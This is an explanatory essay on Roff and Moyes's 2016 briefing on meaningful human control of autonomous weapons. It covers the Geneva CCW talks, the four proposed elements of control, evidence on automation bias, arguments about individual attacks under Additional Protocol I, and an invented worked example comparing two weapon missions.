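# Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing on meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

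## What the briefing is and why it was written

Meaningful human control is the level of human control over the use of force that its advocates consider necessary. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) as a short briefing for diplomats in Geneva. They proposed that such control has four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a potential for intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They also argued that a human must exercise this control over each individual attack, and that orders for a whole operation are not enough.

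An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The US Department of Defense has used a similar definition since 2012, which includes systems that a human supervises and can override. Roff told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, that nobody really knows whether "select" in the American definition means anything more than "detect". She and Moyes focus on a weapon's critical functions, which are identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them. Few people worry about a drone that only navigates by itself. International humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, applies to the critical functions. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage,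 and to take precautions.

### The talks in Geneva

The briefing's readers were delegates to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that states deem excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty is a framework to which members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, which gives the large military powers a reason to keep participating and gives each of them a veto. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the April 2016 meeting needed consensus even to adopt its recommendations for further work.

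Campaigners knew that CCW talks could fall short. In *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban, Wareham (2016) recalls that CCW members agreed only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996. Canada then took the issue outside the CCW, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty followed. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to deal with them in 2006.

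CCW members put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in May 2014 and April 2015, which lasted nine days in total. Experts gave presentations and delegations responded, but nobody negotiated a text. After the second meeting, Morley (2015) reported in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* wide agreement that controlling such weapons was important but no consensus on how to do it.

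Delegates disagreed about whether and how to define "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), the CCW's term for these weapons. According to Boulanin's *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (2016), China held that talks without a clear definition would have no focus, while France and the United States thought it too early to define a future technology. British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with a human level of understanding of their situation, which no existing weapon had. Delegates also disagreed about whether these weapons could comply with the law. Supporters of a ban believed they never could, while France, Britain and the United States said that nobody could yet tell. Israel and the Czech Republic suggested that a machine might apply the rules better than a soldier, since it feels neither fear nor anger.

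Much of the debate was about machines that nobody had seen. Delegates could instead start from human control, by describing what people do now when they use weapons and asking which of those tasks people must keep doing.

### The authors and the grant

In April 2016 Roff was a senior research fellow in politics and international relations at Oxford, a research scientist at Arizona State University's Global Security Initiative and a fellow of the New America Foundation. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that works on policy and law to prevent harm from weapons.

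The organisation takes its name from article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Governments carry out these checks, known as "Article 36 reviews", without the organisation's involvement. According to Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*, the organisation published a separate paper that same April arguing that such reviews are insufficient for autonomous weapons.

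The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, funded the work. According to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, the institute called for research on the dangers of artificial intelligence in January 2015, Elon Musk donated $10 million, and Roff won funds for a joint project with Article 36. The grant record, Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, gives the sum as $136,918 and lists Roff at the University of Denver. The briefing names Arizona State University as the grantee, in partnership with Article 36, so the award seems to have moved with her. The plan was for Article 36 to take the results to diplomats. The project also paid for a database of weapon systems, 284 by Kumar's count, in which Roff coded what each system could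 do without a human.

The briefing was research with a policy aim. Wareham describes both Roff and Moyes as members of the campaign for a ban, and Moyes worked for the organisation that had coined the phrase "meaningful human control". However, they do not call for a ban in the briefing. They ask states to accept a requirement of human control first and then work out which weapons do not meet it.

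### How the phrase spread

People spoke of "human control" over weapons well before they spoke of "meaningful human control". In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found the shorter phrase in a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and in the 2012 US policy, and credited Article 36 with the longer one.

The briefing grew out of a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from his ministry had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, was "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the minister's pledge needed to be more specific. Someone always sets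 some parameters for a weapon's mission, it said, so setting parameters is not enough control on its own. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named three requirements: adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. Roff and Moyes kept all three in 2016 and added the qualities of the technology and the capacity to intervene.

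Campaigners took up the phrase within months, though they did not always apply it to the same thing. Human Rights Watch (2013) told CCW members that November that humans should keep meaningful control over "targeting and kill decisions". Governments then took up the idea of human control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch's memorandum for the April 2016 meeting, counted at least nine states that had raised it at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 in 2015. Boulanin counted 18 delegations that referred directly to *meaningful* human control in 2015. The lower figure is the better guide to how far Article 36's wording had spread, since the higher one includes governments that preferred "appropriate" or "effective".

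Supportive governments also committed themselves to different things. Denmark wanted all use of force to remain under meaningful human control. The Netherlands said at the April 2016 meeting that it would not support deploying weapons without such control, but in the same statement declined to back a moratorium. The United States and Israel preferred to speak of appropriate human judgment. France asked how anyone would put the concept into practice, and India warned against a rush to judgment.

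Sympathetic analysts also saw this weakness. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that, without a clear definition, the phrase could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that appeared to settle issues it had not addressed. They proposed a definition with three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. A definition therefore already existed when Roff and Moyes wrote their briefing, but the delegates they were writing for had heard the phrase for two years and still had not agreed on what it required.

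### The two premises

Roff and Moyes derive the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine (software as well as robots) to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clear understanding or awareness, does not have substantive control.

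Few governments would dispute the first premise. Article 36 had observed in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum to CCW delegates, that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting back. But the premise excludes very little, because almost any weapon has somebody who switches it on. The second premise excludes more, including the easiest way to satisfy the first, which is to put a person somewhere in the process and call the result human control. The 2013 memorandum had made the same point with the example of an operator who pressed a button every time a light came on and had no other information.

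Neither premise specifies how much understanding a commander needs. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, depends entirely on sensors and processors for the decision, and leaves computers to guide the missile. They consider this meaningful human control. The pilot and the button-presser both rely on a machine's indications, so if Horowitz and Scharre are right, that reliance cannot be the fault in the button-presser's case. The two people differ in how much they know about the target, the weapon and the surroundings.

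Roff and Moyes accept that the premises leave this open, so they use "meaningful" chiefly to mark a concept that still needs collective definition. They often write just "human control" and mean the same thing. Moyes defended the choice of word in another paper for the same meeting, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). He argued that diplomats could write "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead, but would still have to spell out what the control consists of. He liked "meaningful" because it is broad, does not depend on context as "appropriate" does, and implies human meaning rather than something bureaucratic.

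This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness. UNIDIR noted that treaties on the conduct of war already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". The reply is weaker against the United States, which also objected to the word "control". According to Boulanin, American delegates doubted that the word suits situations in which no human can intervene directly. Human Rights Watch also thought the choice of word mattered in practice, because "control" is more likely than "judgment" to mean that a person can reverse a machine's decision on a particular attack. The April 2016 meeting did not resolve the matter. Its recommendations use the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which the German chair, Michael Biontino, called a rapprochement between the two camps and Wareham called awkward.

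### The questions left to negotiation

Roff and Moyes list four issues for states to negotiate. They expect many of the answers to be political, because governments will favour the formulations that suit their wider interests.

A requirement for meaningful human control could apply to the technology or to the situation in which someone uses it. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, while others spoke of control over weapon systems or their critical functions. The choice matters because a weapon that performs well on a test range may become uncontrollable when a commander sends it over a crowded city for a day. A rule about attacks could forbid that mission even if a rule about weapons permitted it.

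In their joint briefing, Roff and Moyes leave open how much control designers can program into the machine. Article 36's 2013 memorandum had examined this question using sensor-fused munitions. A commander positions a search area and fires, and the munition's sensors then look for a programmed pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The munition strikes the first object that matches. The programmers chose the pattern and the commander chose the area, but nobody chose the object, which could be a tractor or a school bus if it gives off similar heat. In his own paper, Moyes rejects the idea that programming can replace the legal judgement an attack requires.

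One question is whether present practice should set the norm for human control. Armed forces already accept limits on their control over some weapons. If whatever they do now is acceptable by definition, ship-mounted systems that automatically shoot down missiles pass without examination. A stricter norm could condemn weapons that hardly anyone objects to. UNIDIR cites Scharre's observation that many of these weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre therefore hold that any usable concept has to account for how people have used weapons to date. Article 36, by contrast, wanted evidence of present practice so that others could judge governments' assurances about future weapons, and it pressed governments to explain how they ensure control over the weapons they already own.

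Roff and Moyes ask whether there is a fundamental minimum of human control, and whether anyone can tell by inspecting a technology if it meets that minimum. They do not set the minimum or specify how far a person can be, in distance or time, from the use of force and still control it.

### Moyes's companion paper

*Key elements of meaningful human control* is a separate paper from the joint briefing, though the two are easily confused. Moyes wrote it as background to his remarks on 12 April, in the session on meaningful human control and related concepts (UNODA, 2016). Roff had spoken the previous afternoon on autonomy in existing weapons. Moyes's paper draws on his work with Roff under the grant and repeats the briefing's two premises and most of its list of elements.

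In their joint briefing, Roff and Moyes follow control from a weapon's design through its use to accountability afterwards, and they discuss the responsibilities of engineers and scientists in that process. In his own paper, Moyes gives more space to the law of attacks. He also proposes a working definition for the CCW, under which "lethal autonomous weapons systems" would be those that operate with elements of autonomy and without the necessary forms of human control. Delegates using that definition would have to agree on what control is necessary before they could say which weapons it covers.

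The joint briefing's list also has "timely human action" where Moyes's has "timely human judgement and action". Article 36's own summary of his paper adds to the confusion by leaving out "judgement". Roff and Moyes explain in the briefing that the action they have in mind rests on contextual reasoning and judgment, so the two papers agree in substance. But a reader who sees only the joint list could think that the operator who presses "fire" whenever the light comes on meets its third element, because he has acted promptly.

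## Checking a weapon system against the four elements

Roff and Moyes present the four elements as features that increase human control over any technology, then apply them to weapons. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they give no test procedures. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) partly fills that gap with questions under each element for officials who review new weapons. The organisation wrote it for the November 2017 meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that replaced the informal meetings.

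### Predictable, reliable and transparent technology

A technology is predictable if it functions as expected within known parameters. This depends on its design, production, storage and maintenance. A commander activates a weapon to bring about a particular outcome, and if she cannot foresee what the weapon will do, she is only taking a chance. The weapon's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, so results from a test range are evidence only about similar places. Designers therefore have to tell commanders where the weapon will and will not work as intended.

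An assessor would ask for test data on the parts of the system that identify, select and strike targets. She would also ask what conditions the tests covered and what has changed since. Article 36 wants a new review whenever a software change affects how people control the system, or when someone connects a human-directed armed drone to a separate computer that gives it targeting instructions. Even so, a system's unpredictability may stay hidden until its surroundings change. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, retells a famous and perhaps apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones with high accuracy, but had learned to distinguish cloudy skies from sunny ones.

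Reliability concerns how often a system fails and what happens when it does. Roff and Moyes assume that all tools break, so they ask for graceful degradation, meaning that a malfunctioning system fails in safe stages rather than catastrophically. An assessor would want failure rates and an account of what the weapon does when it loses a sensor, its power or its link to the operator.

Some existing munitions, such as sensor-fused munitions, can destroy themselves if they detect nothing that matches their programmed profile, as Musco Eklund (2020) notes in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This safeguard does not help if a faulty sensor registers a match where there is none, and an assessor should worry more about that case.

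Transparency means that an operator can query the system about its decisions, goals and reasoning. Designers have to give it clear goals, subgoals and constraints that operators can understand, and an interface that suits the people who will actually use it. Roff and Moyes also consider a commander who changes her mind. The system has to adopt her new goal, and she needs a way to confirm that it has. Without transparency, she cannot tell whether the weapon is sound or has so far been right for a bad reason.

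An assessor could ask ordinary operators, while they are tired and short of time, what the system is looking for, what it must not hit and why it picked the last object. If they cannot answer, the system fails the test. Systems that use deep neural networks are likely to do badly on this test. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) observe in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that many AI systems are hard to understand fully, even for their designers. Kwik adds that techniques for explaining such systems must be built in at the design stage, because a commander who is about to launch cannot add them.

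### Accurate information for the user

A user who understands a weapon well can still hit the wrong thing by misjudging the situation. Roff and Moyes describe technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into an outcome in a particular context. The user therefore needs accurate information about the outcome sought and the outcomes to avoid, how the technology works, and where and when it will operate.

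Many of Article 36's questions here concern the target profile, the sensor data the weapon treats as a sign of a target. An assessor would ask which military objects match the profile, which other objects and people also match it, and what could disrupt the matching in different conditions. She would then ask whether a commander can know enough about the area and period in which the weapon may strike, and about the munition's physical effects there. The answers affect one another, since a broad profile that might be tolerable for ten minutes over an empty valley might not be for a day over a town. If this element is missing, the commander can't say what besides her intended target could trigger the weapon.

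Users rarely gather all this information themselves. They get it from other people and systems, and how much they trust it depends on factors like the source's past record and whether they can verify the information. Roff and Moyes warn that over-confidence in these systems can produce bias.

### The evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on automated systems. A person may follow a system's bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission).

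The most recent experiments on a military targeting task found the opposite problem. In two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) tested the effect of a close replica of an AI system that armed forces use to support targeting decisions. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to what appears to be the researchers' own summary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but they warn that this is a single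 study with clear limitations.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did find some. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from a 2022 survey in nine countries. On the easier tasks, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong AI advice predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

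Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets, five trials each, four in nine with AI). The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

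Other research suggests that automation bias depends a lot on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker or absent when the participants were experts doing a task from their own work.

This evidence does not settle the matter for autonomous weapons, because people in the targeting experiments acted on a machine's advice, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to notice that something is wrong and stop the weapon. The supervisor's most likely error is one of omission, which Kahn and colleagues could not test. They cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If that applies to weapons, a more reliable weapon may make its operators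 less watchful, so an improvement under one element would weaken another. An assessor should therefore test the crew together with the machine, and include trials in which the machine is wrong and trials in which it gives no alert.

### Timely action and intervention

Roff and Moyes require a person to start the technology while the information behind the decision is still relevant. They also want some means of timely intervention afterwards. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to hours or days, depending on the technology, the context, the harm that could result and the structures of accountability. The range is wide because deadlines vary greatly. A commander attacking a bunker in an empty desert may rely on yesterday's pictures, while pictures of a vehicle in traffic are out of date within seconds. A fault inside a fast electronic system may do damage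 before anyone could notice it.

No person can act in picoseconds, so Roff and Moyes allow "another system, process, or human" to intervene. This concession is awkward in an account of human control, because if one machine may stop another, a weapon that nobody can influence after launch could pass the test. However, they add that the key is for one or more people to be able to act and intervene, and to be identifiable if they fail to act.

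The two statements are compatible if the automatic safeguard carries out a decision that a person has already made. For example, a commander exercises control in advance when she sets the weapon to shut down if it crosses a boundary she has chosen. The statements conflict if the safeguard has to judge something she did not foresee, such as whether people who have just arrived near the target are civilians. The safeguard itself would then have to be assessed for human control. The concession is therefore defensible for simple cut-offs, but an automatic safeguard cannot replace human intervention when a situation calls for fresh judgment.

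In its 2017 questions, Article 36 does not repeat the concession. It asks how long the system may run, how many times it may apply force, what it reports back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its parameters. An exercise would reveal a failure if a launch relied on outdated information or a stop command arrived after the strike.

Governments and experts disagree about whether every weapon needs a means of human intervention. Musco Eklund reports that Sweden pointed out that many uncontroversial weapons, such as sensor-fused munitions, cannot be called off once launched. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an independent expert group, wants operators to be able to override a system at any point. The briefing's phrase, "a potential for timely intervention", does not settle this disagreement.

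### Accountability to a certain standard

Accountability means that, after an attack, investigators establish who was responsible and those people face sanctions that fit the wrongdoing and the harm. Roff and Moyes also want it to work before an attack, because people who expect to answer for what they do, or fail to do, have a reason to check the weapon, question the intelligence or call off the launch. Primary responsibility may lie with the person whose actions most directly tie the system together, but the organisations that produce the system should also answer for it.

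Without accountability, the other elements depend on goodwill, because an engineer can skip a test or an operator can approve whatever appears on the screen without facing consequences. An assessor would ask who certified the software, who maintains the weapon, who authorises its use and who is accountable if nobody intervenes. Article 36 calls for procedures that allow for command responsibility, which is a commander's liability for the crimes of subordinates, and for accountability for the system's technical performance. An assessor can look for failures in advance by rehearsing the inquiry into a strike that went wrong. The arrangements are inadequate if everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else.

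Accountability is less obviously a form of control. A state could make a scapegoat of a commander by punishing her for the actions of a weapon she could not direct. Accountability strengthens control only when someone already has the knowledge and means to act.

### How much control is enough

All four elements are matters of degree, and Roff and Moyes do not say how much of each is enough. They ask, for example, for "sufficient" predictability, reliability and transparency, and "sufficient" confidence in the information. Two governments could therefore assess the same weapon against the four elements and reach opposite verdicts without either misreading the briefing.

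Musco Eklund examined this problem in a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, comparing definitions of meaningful human control from governments, campaigners, experts and the International Committee of the Red Cross. She found that several elements recurred, including predictability, understanding of the weapon and its environment, and the ability to intervene. But words like "predictability" and "understanding" have no settled meaning, and the parties disagreed on basic questions, such as whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation. She concluded that the concept was still too undefined to base any regulation on, though the key elements were a useful starting point for further discussion.

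Roff and Moyes anticipated this complaint. They concede that sufficiency may be difficult to specify in detail, but reply that where to draw the line is a political choice and not a purely technical one. They are right that testing can't settle the matter. Tests might show that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred, but not whether that rate is acceptable. However, their reply does little to help an official who has to approve or reject a weapon before governments have made the choice. She can use the elements to compare two designs or to expose a manufacturer who has no answers, but not to justify a threshold for approval.

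Article 36 also chose not to set clear limits in 2017. It proposed that states accept a legal obligation to ensure human control and develop guidance for weapon reviews alongside it. Without the obligation, it reasoned, reviewers would have no specific basis for demanding answers. General questions are useful because they can apply to technologies nobody has thought of yet. But states conduct these reviews themselves, so each would decide whether its own weapons allow enough control.

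### Two attempts to be more exact

Kwik started from Musco Eklund's list and blamed much of the vagueness on listing criteria without relating them to one another. Kwik derived five elements from statements and papers published between 2013 and 2021, and put them in the order a commander would meet them. *Awareness* means understanding the weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact. In *weaponeering*, the commander decides whether to use the weapon. If she does, she can exercise *context control* by limiting its targets, area and running time, or by keeping civilians away. Awareness and context control make *prediction* possible. *Accountability* comes last because a commander can fairly be held to account if she could foresee the result and launched anyway.

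Kwik's order improves on the briefing's. The briefing lists predictability first among the qualities of the technology, but notes that outcomes also depend on context. Kwik treats predictability as a result, which a commander can improve by narrowing the mission even when she cannot improve the machine. Kwik also makes the decision not to use a weapon central, while Roff and Moyes do not list it as an element. However, Kwik leaves out weapon design and acquisition, so transparency and reliability matter only as things the commander needs to know about. Kwik treats live intervention as a disputed part of context control, because it was the only point on which some sources actively objected to what others demanded. Like the briefing, Kwik sets no threshold, and leaves later work to determine how much awareness the law requires.

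In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires a system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, including moral ones. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can and cannot do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. A test of predictability can miss a failure of tracking. A sensor-fused munition may be entirely predictable and still strike a school bus whose heat matches its target profile, because it cannot respond to the reasons for sparing the bus.

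In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, tries to make these conditions usable for any autonomous technology. He sets out nine principles and maps the people who influence a system, from its user outwards to trainers, manufacturers, regulators and society. He criticises Kwik for concentrating on a single operator, and brings back the designers and organisations that Roff and Moyes had included. He adds that people should keep improving the system and their own skills after it enters service. He also calls for redundancy, which he considers missing from existing theory, although Roff and Moyes had partly covered it with graceful degradation and intervention by another system.

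Because his framework has to cover cars and surgical robots as well as weapons, Calvert drops the individual attack as the unit of control and includes no separate principle for timeliness. He admits that tracking is hard to measure, since someone has to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. Tracing has proved easier. In earlier work on automated driving, he and his colleagues devised a score for how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. A similar score for weapons would make comparisons more exact, but governments would still have to set the minimum acceptable score.

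## Deciding whether a commander controls an individual attack

Roff and Moyes, unlike Calvert, build their account of weapons around the individual attack. They sort the means of control into three layers: before (*ante bellum*), during (*in bello*) and after (*post bellum*) hostilities.

Before hostilities, people design, test and buy a weapon and train others to use it. Roff and Moyes want engineers to build in human control at this stage. As a precedent, they cite the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared the consequences. But they doubt that weapon designers will act unprompted, since there is no agreed form of control to design for and military secrecy limits public debate. During hostilities, a commander who has been given the weapon and guidance on it decides whether to use it at a particular place and time. Afterwards, investigators and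 courts deal with what went wrong.

The middle layer, control during an attack, determines what the other two require because that is when a weapon identifies, selects and strikes its targets. Designers need to know what an operator has to judge before they can decide what the operator's screen should show, and investigators need to know whose judgement it was before they can assign blame. Even a well-tested weapon with a clear chain of responsibility fails the requirement for meaningful human control if nobody judged the attack in which it was used.

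### The argument from Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do what they can to verify that the target is a military one, choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. From this, Roff and Moyes reason roughly as follows:

1. The law addresses people. A machine can carry out a process that a commander has anticipated, but it cannot apply a legal rule.
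2. People who must take precautions in an attack need enough control over the attack to act on them.
3. The right precautions depend on the circumstances, so a person has to judge each attack separately.
4. Attacks belong to the tactical level of war, below the operational and strategic levels at which senior commanders plan. A senior commander's orders for a whole operation therefore do not amount to control over the attacks within it.
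5. A weapon may not go on from one attack to another unless a person has judged the new attack and ordered it.

*Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes's companion paper for Article 36, draws on other articles of the protocol to support case-by-case judgement. An attack must be directed at a specific military objective, and an object counts as one only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. It must also be possible to cancel or suspend an attack. Moyes concludes that a machine cannot set its own military objectives. His practical reason for judging at the tactical level is that a government could otherwise find a large operation lawful on its broad expected results, even though some of its strikes were unlawful in themselves.

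The claim that the law addresses people is sound, and the United States accepts it too. Roff and Moyes's further claim, that people must judge each attack individually, is weaker. They infer that the treaty's drafters intended this, but the drafters were writing in the 1970s and may have assumed that people would do the judging. Article 57 also mentions those who *plan* an attack, and planners often work well above the tactical level. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article published by the Australian Army Research Centre, observes that commanders usually settle precautions when they plan the overall attack, not at the tactical level. If so, Article 57 alone does not show that orders from above the tactical level are insufficient.

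Moyes himself denies that existing law straightforwardly puts a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini write that Article 36 argues for *establishing* control over individual attacks as a legal requirement. That is the better reading, because Roff and Moyes propose a rule that would preserve the way the law has worked so far. They draw on the treaty for support but don't prove that it already contains the rule.

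### What counts as one attack

Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but sets no maximum area, duration or number of targets. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that a single attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and they leave open how close together those objects must be and how long the attack may last. Current practice suggests some limits, but a weapon that can strike widely scattered objects of one type would be hard to fit within them.

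The treaty's one limit is in Article 51, which forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town or similar concentration of civilians as though they were a single objective. This limit does not apply in open country or at sea.

Uncertainty about what counts as one attack weakens the rule that a weapon may not move from one attack to another without an order. Suppose a ship's defensive system shoots down six missiles in a minute. If the captain ordered a single attack by switching the system on, the rule permits it. If each interception is a separate attack, the rule forbids the system, even though hardly anyone objects to it. Anyone who counts the six interceptions as one attack then has to explain why a day-long hunt for tanks is not also one attack.

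Others also treat the individual attack as the unit without defining how large an attack is. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on how people can keep their role "in decisions to use force in specific attacks". Roff has since expressed doubt about this unit in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay written for CERL, a centre on ethics and the rule of law, just after a 2024 conference in Vienna. She calls the level of attack sensible in concept but less so in weapon reviews, because if a weapon can be used lawfully at all, the level of analysis does not necessarily matter to the reviewer. It still matters to the commander, who has to decide about one particular use of the weapon.

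Roff and Moyes's best guidance on how large a single attack can be comes from their concern with what the commander knows. As an attack covers a larger area or lasts longer, she knows less about each place and moment in it, until she can predict little or nothing. On this approach, an attack is too large when she can no longer foresee its results well enough to make the judgements the law requires.

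### A worked example

The weapons and figures in this example are invented. Weapons A and B have the same sensors and software, and both look for armoured vehicles. Weapon A searches 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes. Weapon B searches 2,000 square kilometres for 12 hours. In both areas, civilian vehicles that match the target profile turn up at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of such encounters is the area multiplied by the time and the rate:

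- Weapon A: 4 × ⅓ × 0.01 ≈ 0.013
- Weapon B: 2,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 240

Weapon B covers 500 times the area for 36 times as long, so its expected number of encounters is 18,000 times as high. If the vehicles appear independently of one another, weapon A has about a 1 in 75 chance of encountering any, while weapon B is practically certain to encounter many. How many it strikes depends on how many munitions it carries and whether anyone stops it.

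Weapon A's commander can have a drone survey the whole area just before she launches, and most of what it shows will still be true 20 minutes later. If she sees farm machinery that might match the profile, she can wait. Weapon B's commander cannot examine 2,000 square kilometres that closely, and her information is half a day old by the end of the mission. She can predict the total quite well, since it will usually fall between about 210 and 270. But she cannot tell which vehicles the weapon will encounter, where it will encounter them or who will be nearby, and she needs those facts to judge an attack on a specific objective.

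Weapon A plausibly satisfies the four elements and weapon B, as described, does not, even though both missions use the same technology. The weapons do about equally well on predictability, reliability and transparency, except that B will probably cross terrain on which it was never tested. A's commander can meet the information requirement, but B's cannot. A's commander also meets the timeliness requirement because she acts while her information is fresh, whereas B's would need a way to watch the weapon through the day and call it off or give it new orders. On accountability, an inquiry could ask A's commander what she saw and why she launched. B's commander could truthfully reply that nobody could have known about that particular vehicle, though the inquiry could still ask why she launched without knowing.

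Weapon A resembles defensive systems already in use. According to the ICRC (2016), effective control over weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets seems to require limits on their task, their targets, and the area and time in which they act by themselves. But tight limits do not guarantee control, because four square kilometres of a busy town could contain far more lookalikes than the example assumes. Article 36 makes the comparison only between environments of equal complexity, and notes that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area of land. Weapon B would match A's figure of 0.013 if lookalikes were 18,000 times rarer where it searched.

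Relabelling B's mission as many small attacks would not help either. If its commander divided the mission into 18,000 pieces the size of A's and approved them all in advance, the expected total would still be 240. Judging each attack separately protects civilians only if somebody checks each piece shortly before the weapon acts and cancels those in which civilians have appeared.

### Whether existing law is enough

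According to Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in April 2016 the UK appeared to be the only state that had explicitly ruled out new international law on these weapons. The government argued that national reviews of new weapons would be enough. Article 36 complained that the government had given no substantive reason, and noted that the UK had taken similar positions early in the processes on incendiary weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

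The Australian Army Research Centre's article gives a fuller argument that the law needs no separate principle of human control. Commanders who want to comply with the existing rules will exercise that control anyway, because they will have to consider the weapon's limits, the likely presence of civilians and the expected military advantage. According to *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, precautions taken during planning and programming are sufficient if the planning assumptions stay valid throughout the weapon's deployment. Weapon A could meet this demanding condition, but B almost certainly could not, so a conscientious lawyer might forbid B's mission under existing law.

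Roff and Moyes worry that a less conscientious government could call B's twelve hours a single attack, weigh the total expected civilian harm against the value of destroying an armoured brigade, and declare the result proportionate. It would have complied with the law only in form, because nobody would have judged any individual strike. They therefore consider it inadequate to say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law, since new technology can stretch the meaning of "attack" from the tactical level to the operational and strategic levels. Article 36 applies this point to weapon reviews, arguing that a review cannot be a reliable safeguard if the weapon under review is changing the meaning of the tests. Reviews were also far from universal. Article 36 (2016) counted only six states that had given even a short outline of their review procedures in the talks on autonomous weapons.

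The loophole identified in this reply is real, though Roff and Moyes cite no government that has exploited it. Their own rule has a similar weakness, since "meaningful human control over individual attacks" also depends on how broadly governments define "attack". They can answer that the four elements test whether an attack is too large, whatever a government calls it. A twelve-hour attack fails that test because its commander lacks current information. But this answer works only if governments accept the elements and roughly agree on how much information is sufficient.

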